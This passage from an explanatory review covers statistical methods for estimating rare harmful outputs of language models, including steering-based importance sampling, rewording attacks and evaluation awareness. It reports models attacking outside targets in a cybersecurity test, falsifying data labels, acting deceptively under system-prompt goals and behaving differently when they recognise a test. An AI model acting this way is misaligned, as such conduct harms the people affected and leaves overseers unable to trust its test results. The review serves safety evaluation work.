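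The other technique is switching, where the steered model writes the first t tokens and the target writes the rest. Tokens after the switch have a probability ratio of exactly 1, so they don't affect the weight. If the steered model writes only 10 of the 100 tokens, the 5% difference grows to a factor of 1.6 instead of 130. But if t is too small, the target may go back to refusing and the proposal will produce few failures.

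The tester now has to choose λ, α and t together. Angell and colleagues do this with the cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events. They first draw trial responses using many random combinations of settings and have the judge label them. Then they choose the combination φ that maximizes

(1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × h(yᵢ) × ln q_φ(yᵢ)

where w is now the target's probability divided by the probability under the random mix of settings. Acceptable responses drop out because h is 0. The sum is therefore largest for a proposal that is likely to produce the observed failures, especially those that the target itself would produce most often. Scoring a new combination doesn't require any new responses, because the tester only has to calculate the probability it would give to the old ones.

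This brings the proposal as close to the ideal one as the settings allow, but a kind of failure missing from the trial responses has no influence on the choice of settings. Angell and colleagues ran the trials on 10% of their requests and used the chosen settings for every request, so a request with an unusual way of failing might get a poor proposal.

### How well importance sampling worked

Angell and colleagues estimated the query risk of the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment, using 1,000 responses from the proposal for each. Most of these estimates agreed closely with estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The saving is useful but far smaller than the 10,000-fold saving in the ideal example,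 where all the failures had equal weights.

The method also worked for two kinds of misbehavior on harmless requests, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers tested each with 20 leading questions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

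The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. A request with a true risk of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 ordinary responses, and the researchers left requests with no failures out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are also far too low to check, such as a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request. That estimate could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to fail.

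Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could establish independently. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, creates the proposal by training the model's weights. It replaces the yes/no event with a smooth score that training can increase, so it needs no examples of the event to start. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model at each token, and the method adjusts this penalty during training based on the effective sample size.

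This method was tested on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of tests, Token Presence, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even counting training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated runs fell within, on average, a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in a million from one in five million.

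### Tilting the original model's outputs

Dorman and colleagues don't need a second model. They define a tilted distribution, in which responses with extreme scores are more common:

p_λ(y) = p(y) × e^(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

Here φ(y) is a graded score for the response, λ is the strength of the tilt (not the steering strength from before), and Z(λ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favors high scores. Suppose that a model's answers about a cleaning recipe have harm scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and λ is −10:

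| Harm score | Original probability | Multiplied by | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 1 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 148 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 22,026 | 0.472 |

A response that used to appear once in 10,000 samples now appears about 47% of the time. Z is 4.66 in this example, so the tester can recover the original probability as 0.472 × 4.66 / 22,026 = 0.0001.

A tester can't draw from the tilted distribution directly, because the model writes one token at a time and the score depends on the whole response. Dorman and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample is a modified version of the last. Their version, transition path sampling, comes from the simulation of molecules:

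1. Start with any response from the model and choose a random point in it.
2. Keep the text before that point and have the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new response if the tilt favors it. Otherwise, accept it with probability e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)).
4. If the new response is rejected, count the old one again. Then go back to the first step.

With λ at −10, the chain always accepts a change from a score of 0 to 0.5, but accepts the reverse only 0.7% of the time. If it runs for long enough, it visits responses in the tilted proportions. The token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the original model writes the new endings, so a tester needs only the text. (When responses differ in length, the rule also includes the ratio of the old length to the new.)

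One tilt rarely covers the whole range of scores, since a weak tilt misses the extremes and a strong one misses everything else. The researchers therefore run a series of tilts and combine the samples, weighting each response by

w(y) = 1 / Σⱼ [aⱼ × e^(−λⱼφ(y)) / Z(λⱼ)]

where aⱼ is the share of samples that came from tilt j. The values of Z are unknown, but each is itself an average that the pooled samples can estimate. This gives one equation for each tilt, and a computer solves them together. The technique is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR. It works only if neighboring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores, because otherwise nothing links their probabilities.

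### What tilting found in children's stories

Dorman and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They wanted to know how often it would write something very hard to read. They scored each story with the automated readability index, which increases with the length of words and sentences. Each story continued the same opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens.

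They compared about 4.2 million ordinary samples with about 8 million tilted ones. Each set used roughly 400 million tokens, because a tilted sample requires rewriting only half a story on average. Tilting reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could, and gave much narrower confidence intervals for the rarest scores. However, some of these estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the chains, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

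Many of the least readable sampled stories were very repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model gave this text a high probability, although nothing like it was in the training data.

The sampler also got stuck on repetitive stories. Once a strongly tilted chain reached one, almost any new ending scored lower, so the chain rejected it. The researchers discarded the samples for any tilt at which parallel chains had not converged on the same distribution.

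The method has two further limits that matter for safety testing. A yes/no judge can't guide the chain, because it gives the same score to an acceptable response that is close to failing and one that is far from it. Dorman and colleagues suggest a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words, but the method will have difficulty finding failures that don't raise this count. The first few tokens of a response, which often determine whether a model refuses, are also hard to change. In a 100-token response, only about one cut in twenty affects the first five tokens, and such a cut discards nearly everything that gave the response its score.

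Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with verified probabilities and found that it never produced an event rarer than about one in 100,000. They blame its reliance on small changes, which rarely lead from one isolated kind of response to another.

### Splitting and merging partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo works with a population of samples and repeatedly copies the promising ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to rare prompts and describes how it turns one small probability into a product of larger ones. If an event has a probability of one in 10,000, a tester can set three intermediate levels so that one sample in ten passes each of the four stages, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, the standard error would be about 19% of the true value, compared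 with about 158% for 4,000 ordinary samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to responses while the model is still writing them. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses them after a few tokens. A program sorts them into two groups: 990 that look like refusals and 10 that look as if they might comply. The tester randomly drops responses from the first group and copies responses in the second until each group has 500, then divides each group's original total weight equally among its responses. Each response in the first group now has a weight of 0.99 / 500 = 0.00198, and each in the second has a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002.

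The original model then continues all 1,000 responses, including the copies, which can develop differently. If 1% of the promising ones end in failure, the tester sees about five failures, and the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001. Without the copying, the ten promising responses would have had only about a 10% chance of producing a failure. In practice, testers repeat the sorting and copying several times.

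The estimate is unbiased under any rule for sorting the responses, but a poor rule makes it very unreliable. A harm score is not very informative early in a response, because the first few tokens seldom contain anything harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore first group responses by the model's internal activations and switch to the harm score later.

They compared this with an older method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and with the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that the twisted method learns functions, called twists, that guide sampling toward the target distribution. A tester can use the twists to decide which partial responses to copy, or multiply the model's next-token probabilities by them to make a proposal distribution.

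In the first test, the researchers estimated how often TinyStories-33M would continue one prompt with a toxic story. They used 14,336 samples for each estimate and repeated each method 40 times. The last row of the table comes from the binomial formula and is included for comparison.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
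| Importance sampling | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

The best version of the new method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The two older methods' estimates varied more than those from ordinary sampling would have, although they were zero far less often. For every method, the standard deviation was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run could easily be several times too high or too low. The reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ is also uncertain, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

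On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble came closest to the reference rate in all three categories in the paper's main table. These failures were fairly common, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. The importance-sampling proposal also seems to have worked badly, since only 2.3% of its responses in the disinformation category were failures, compared with 2.6% for the model itself. A better-tuned proposal might have done much better.

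### When the definition of failure changes

A tester may want to reuse old samples after the rules change, such as when a developer revises its model specification. Liu and colleagues tested this by collecting samples for one definition of a toxic story and then lowering the threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the old samples, importance sampling gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the twisted method gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, both about 60% too low. Three versions of the weighted ensemble that began with activations came within about 2% of the reference.

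The older methods concentrated on stories that met the original definition, so they had few examples of the milder toxicity that the new definition added. A perfect proposal for the old definition would never produce outputs that count as failures only under the new one. The weighted ensemble always continues responses with the original model, so its estimates stay unbiased under any definition, but they can still be imprecise if the old groups predict the new failures poorly.

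### Proved lower bounds

Sampling estimates could be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a number that is certain to be no higher than the true query risk, provided the judge's verdicts define what counts as harmful.

A program searches the tree of possible responses. At each step, it picks the most promising unfinished response and extends it with each of its K most likely next tokens. A response is promising if it has a high probability and the model's internal activations on it resemble those on harmful examples. The judge grades each extended response. If it is harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. If not, the program keeps it for later. The program uses half its budget on this search and the other half to extend the best remaining responses with their most likely next tokens.

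In the bleach example, "Yes" has a probability of 0.01 as a first token. If the judge marks it as harmful, the program adds 0.01 to the lower bound without examining its continuations. If the search then stops before it finds "Well, yes", which has a probability of 0.009, the bound is 0.01 and the true query risk is 0.019.

The lower bound is still valid if a poor guide to the tree makes the search miss harmful responses, but it is less useful. The query risk is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses, and probabilities can't be negative, so leaving some out can't increase the total. The program also stops at each harmful branch, so it never counts a response twice.

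The same reasoning gives no upper limit, because the unexplored branches could be harmful. To prove an upper limit, a tester would have to find complete responses that are harmless and subtract their total probability from 100%. When responses are longer than a few tokens, the ones anyone could check have a tiny total probability, so this limit would usually be close to 100%.

Nazeri and colleagues gave each test a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a maximum response length of 128 tokens. In most of the tests, the judge was a list of banned words. These are the results at temperature 1.0 with K set to 20:

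| Request | Model | Failure rate in ordinary sampling | 95% interval from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients | Phi-4 | 0 | 0–28.4% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Explosive ingredients | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0–5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wi-Fi hacking tools | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0–9.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0–11.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Explosive ingredients | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0–6.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
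| Bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 0.06–13.1% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wi-Fi hacking tools | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 2.7–23.5% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five tests, the search proved that failures were possible when ordinary sampling had found none. But the budget allowed only about 11 to 69 ordinary responses per test, so it is unsurprising that sampling found no failures. In the last test, a tenth of the ordinary responses were failures, while the proved bound was more than 13 orders of magnitude below the bottom of the sampling interval.

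The bounds are low because each branch of the tree has little probability. If the harmful part of a response begins after 30 tokens that each had a probability of 0.5, the branch adds less than one in a billion to the bound. The method therefore works best for failures that appear within the first few tokens. More computation raises the bound, but perhaps not by much if the failures are spread over millions of wordings.

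The search can still find failures that random sampling would miss. In Phi-4, it found that the odd fragment "IAA" was often among the ten most likely tokens, and that the model gave harmful answers after producing it. Developers could use such examples in training and use the bound to check other methods, since an importance-sampling estimate well below it must leave out some failures.

### Choosing a method

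The methods differ in what they need from the model and the judge, and in how they go wrong:

| Method | Access to the model | Judge | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Weights and token probabilities | Verdicts on complete responses | Misses a kind of failure, so the estimate is too low |
| Tilted Markov chain | Text only, but must be able to continue a partial response | Graded score | Gets stuck near one extreme response |
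| Weighted ensemble | Same as above, plus activations for the best results | Verdicts on complete responses and a guide for partial ones | Poor grouping, so most runs return zero |
| Proved lower bound | Token probabilities, plus activations to guide the search | Verdicts on fragments that later text never reverses | Bound is far below the true risk |

A developer has full access to its own models and can use any of these methods. Outside testers usually can't steer a closed model, so a Markov chain or a weighted ensemble guided only by a harm score is more realistic for them, if the provider lets them continue partial responses. A proved bound also requires probabilities from the same sampling settings as the product. If the software considers only the 20 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, the bound may not hold for a model that samples from all tokens.

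Missing a kind of failure is the most serious problem because it makes a model look safer than it is, often without any warning in the results. One precaution is to run several proposals built in different ways and compare the failures they find. If a second proposal finds a heavily weighted kind of failure that the first never produced, the first estimate was too low. It is reassuring if both find the same failures, but they could still be missing the same kind, especially if both came from steering the same model in similar directions.

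Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small models. The largest model in these fixed-prompt tests was Phi-4, with about 14 billion parameters, and none of the tests used a reasoning model or a multi-turn conversation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential Monte Carlo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but varied the prompts, used greedy decoding and looked for excessively long output.

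Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight covers the private reasoning as well as the answer. For a conversation, the weights for each of the model's turns multiply together, and a simulated user writes the other turns. The formulas remain correct, but the weights could become extremely uneven. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens, a 0.1% difference in the ratio at each token changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000. Switching back to the target early would limit this, but only if the first few tokens of reasoning are enough to lead the model to a failure.

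## How wording, settings and signs of testing change the distribution

Each method so far estimates the query risk of one exact prompt under one set of conditions, including the wording, temperature, system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation and any sign of a test. Changing any of these changes the output distribution, and the new risk can lie far outside the old confidence interval.

### Ordinary rewording

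To measure the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of the 313 harmful requests from their earlier experiment. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase four of them, leaving 309. The paraphrases contained no tricks for getting around a model's training and resembled the different ways people might ask for the same thing. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the query risk of every version.

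Rewording a request often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two requests, one for help spreading prejudice and one for help demeaning someone.

| Request | Model | Risk with original wording | Risk with riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Spreading prejudice | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Spreading prejudice | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
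| Demeaning someone | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Demeaning someone | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Demeaning someone | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

In the first row, the risk rises about 200,000-fold. On average, Phi-4 would give a harmful response about once in a million tries with the original request and about once in five with the riskiest rewrite.

The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the right-hand column probably overstates some of these risks. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the effect is large. When the researchers drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewrites. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

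Some of the difference may come from rewrites that change a request's meaning. One published rewrite leaves out one of the original request's two questions, and another turns a threatening letter into a "hostile note". The judge also reads the request, so new wording could change its verdict on the same answer.

The riskiest wording also varied by model. For the second request in the table, each of the three models had a different riskiest rewrite, so a list of risky wordings from one model may not suit another. It is safer to test many wordings of each request. If people sent Phi-4 the first request in all 26 wordings equally often, and every wording except the riskiest was as safe as the original, the average risk would be about 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's risk.

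### Temperature and random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts the software's random draws. Changing the seed gives a different sample from the same distribution, while changing the temperature changes the distribution. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, and a judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table gives the share of requests whose label differed between seeds at the same temperature.

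| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The labels should never differ at temperature 0. Larsen attributes the differences to small rounding effects in the hardware and to the judge. The judge accounted for at least 9 of the 81 cases for Qwen 2.5.

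Verdicts varied more at higher temperatures, but the models did not help more often. Full help was least common at temperature 1.0 (3.0% of responses), perhaps because some of the text was too incoherent to be useful. By contrast, Nazeri and colleagues found harmful answers only at the higher temperature. Testers therefore can't assume that a high temperature gives the worst case.

Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of the 112 such requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. All 15 requests about self-harm were stable. Larsen suggests that models respond less consistently when the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. The judge may also label those responses less consistently. When Larsen changed judges, the share of requests with varying labels for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 27%.

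### System prompts and task instructions

Instructions can change both a model's failure rate and its advantage over another model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, where models used email, web browsers and other software. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

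| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The older model's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The policy is the default for users, so the smaller ratio is more relevant to them. The rates themselves are much less relevant, because OpenAI designed the tasks to make mistakes more likely.

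Clearer instructions had a larger effect in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when it was not told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. A rate of attacks on outside targets is therefore hard to interpret without the text of the instructions.

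Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar effect on a rarer failure. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. Apollo's earlier report, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, also found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved.

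### Longer conversations

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. The risk per reply can also change, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt. A tester needs the failure rate at each turn to separate the two effects.

OpenAI tests Astra on long conversations about mental health, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers. A judge checks every reply, not just the last one. But the published score is the share of all replies that are safe, so readers can't tell from it whether later replies are riskier.

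### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf and colleagues have a theory of how earlier text can change a model's behavior, called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It describes the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The components might correspond to different sources in the training data, such as polite reference works and abusive forums. A prompt s shifts the weights toward whichever component is more likely to produce that text:

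odds of the ill-behaved component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the ill-behaved component. Every sentence then doubles the odds:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 25 | 97% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

The odds are about even after 20 sentences. If training cut α to one in a billion, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

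The main theorem generalizes this. Let γ be a negative number that the ill-behaved component's average behavior score never exceeds, on the scale from −1 to +1. Let β be a lower limit on how much each new sentence drawn from that component favors it, on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the probability ratio. For any α above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most about

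(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

In the example, β is ln 2. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 25 sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that, in their theory, several defenses delay the change without preventing it. A system prompt in the style of the well-behaved component shifts the odds toward that component, so an attacker needs more text to offset it. The model's own refusals have the same effect in a conversation. Choosing the best of n responses adds ln(n)/β sentences to the text an attacker needs, which is four sentences in the example if n is 16.

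The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't isolate a real ill-behaved component, so they trained a copy of the model to behave badly in one respect and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's behavior turned negative after a few sentences, close to the three their fitted values predicted. An aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. In their experiments, β was roughly 5 to 20, so a typical sentence favored the bad component by a factor of at least 150, far more than the 2 to 1 in the example.

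### Assumptions and objections

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, but the theorem needs a particular kind of mixture. The ill-behaved component must score badly on average after every possible prompt, even one that asks for careful and kind answers. It must also stay distinguishable from the other component however long the text becomes. Nobody has shown that a real chat model divides in this way. The theory also assumes that the model's weights are fixed, its output is unfiltered and the prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could serve as a guardrail.

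Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, point out that the theory treats models as generators of single sentences. They instead model longer responses and divide each prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know) and a query (the way of asking). An attacker can change only the query. They prove a lower limit on the chance that some query will produce harmful answers, assuming that safety training leaves such answers possible and that rewording can move the output distribution by a certain distance.

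This matches the paraphrase experiment more closely, because the paraphrases mostly kept the concept and changed the query. But the theory takes the distance as given, so it can't predict how much a particular paraphrase will raise the risk. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory may not cover conversations with several turns.

Behavior Expectation Bounds could also fit the paraphrase results. The natural logarithm of Phi-4's 200,000-fold change is about 12, within the range of 5 to 20 for one sentence. This is weak support because the range is wide and comes from other models and behaviors. Neither theory can replace measurement, because neither estimates how often ordinary users will send a dangerous prompt.

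### When a model recognizes a test

A prompt can also reveal that a conversation is a test, for example through an implausible scenario or a familiar benchmark question. A model that recognizes this may behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario.

Experiments show that signs of testing can change behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the measurement with a sentence added to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behavior. With the added sentence, almost all the models showed less bias and mentioned a test more often in their written reasoning. The sentence may also have worked as an instruction to be careful, so the experiment doesn't isolate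 the effect of a model recognizing a test without being told.

Other researchers have changed a model's internal activations to reduce the effect of recognizing a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, describes a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been trained for this purpose. Suppressing features linked to suspicion of fake content reduced the model's stated awareness of testing from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These second-hand figures suggest that some failures had not appeared because the model recognized that it was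 being tested, although suppressing features can also damage a model in other ways.

However, the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), stated awareness of being tested stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

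A model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activations and written output of six open models. In every model, a simple measurement of the activations separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the activation measurement barely predicted which responses would mention a test. The measurement may partly reflect differences in topic and style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from ordinary chats.

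A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In AISI's cybersecurity test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only because it correctly believed they were fake, the 12% rate would overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

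### Apollo Research's caveat on GPT-6 Astra

Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at the extra-high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting, but part of that increase may not reflect greater awareness, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a test.

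Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the rate of awareness was high and testing lasted only three days. The news site Transformer quoted only the first reason, and argued that the true rate of awareness could be even higher because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models.

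Heidari and colleagues describe an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

### Why more samples do not remove the bias

In Apollo's test, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, giving a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. The estimate is statistically precise, but it applies only to that test, and Astra might behave differently elsewhere.

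Let a be the share of conversations that the model recognizes as tests, r₁ its failure rate in those conversations and r₀ its failure rate in the rest. The overall rate is

R = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model fails 0.01% of the time when it recognizes a test and 0.5% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes half the test conversations and mistakes 1% of real ones for tests, its failure rate is 0.255% in the test and 0.495% in real use. With 3 failures in 1,000 test responses, the 95% interval would be 0.06% to 0.87%, which includes the real-use rate. A million responses would narrow the interval to about 0.245% to 0.265%, which excludes the real-use rate, because more samples don't correct the bias caused by the model recognizing tests.

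Importance sampling and the other rare-event methods estimate the test's failure rate more efficiently, but they can't correct a difference between the test and real use either.

### What researchers do about it

A common check is to remove the runs in which the model mentions being tested and recalculate the rate. OpenAI did this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding work. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags across all runs and about 57% fewer without those runs, so stated awareness of being tested didn't explain its advantage.

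This check misses conversations where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In the example above, suppose the model mentioned the test in only half the conversations where it recognized one. Removing the conversations that mention it would raise the measured rate from 0.255% to 0.337%, still well below 0.495%. The remaining scenarios may also differ from the excluded ones in other ways, such as being simpler.

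OpenAI also uses a model to read the reasoning behind good results and flag cases where awareness of oversight seems to have led to the good behavior. This is more informative than counting every mention of a test, because a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. OpenAI cautions that the judgment relies on interpreting the reasoning and doesn't establish that awareness caused the behavior.

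Testers can check whether signs of testing affect a model's behavior by changing those signs and keeping the task the same, as *Value Leakage* did. If the model's failure rate falls sharply when the prompt announces a test, its ordinary test results deserve less trust. An unchanged rate is reassuring, but the model may already have recognized the test without the announcement.

Developers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested by steering its activations, but this requires access to the model's internals and can have side effects. Heidari and colleagues found that some steering settings made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, which a careless tester might count as safe. Developers can address the problem more directly by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by replaying real conversations. Models tend to recognize these as tests less often than invented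 scenarios.

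## Forecasting failures on prompts that were not tested

A small change in wording can raise a prompt's query risk by several orders of magnitude, so tests on some prompts reveal little about any single untested prompt. A service that receives a billion messages a day will see many wordings that no tester tried. Researchers estimate how a model will respond to them by extrapolating from the query risks they have measured, or by studying how the model's internal activations vary from prompt to prompt.

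### Why the highest risks form a straight line

Suppose a tester has measured the query risk r of 1,000 prompts and wants to know the worst-query risk among 100,000 prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues first convert each query risk into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

The score rises with the risk. It is about −2.6 for a risk of one in a million, 0.4 for a risk of 50% and 4.6 for a risk of 99%. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a line through the scores can never predict a risk below 0% or above 100%.

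Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts whose score is above ψ. Among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) often falls in a nearly straight line as ψ rises, so each fixed increase in ψ cuts the share of prompts scoring above it by roughly the same factor.

The explanation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding ψ is

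S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner term e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for a tiny ε. This leaves

ln S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β

which is a straight line with slope −1/β. The formula describes the highest score in a batch of prompts, but the tail of the individual scores has the same form, because the highest scores overall are also the highest in their batches.

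The theory doesn't determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text) falls as a power of the amount of computation. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a crude kind of optimization, so −ln r for the riskiest prompt might fall as a power of the number of prompts. The analogy is a good reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that one will fit.

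### From the line to a forecast

Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so the line gives

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

where a is the slope, which is negative, and b is the intercept. Since ln(1/n) = −ln n, the forecast score is

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

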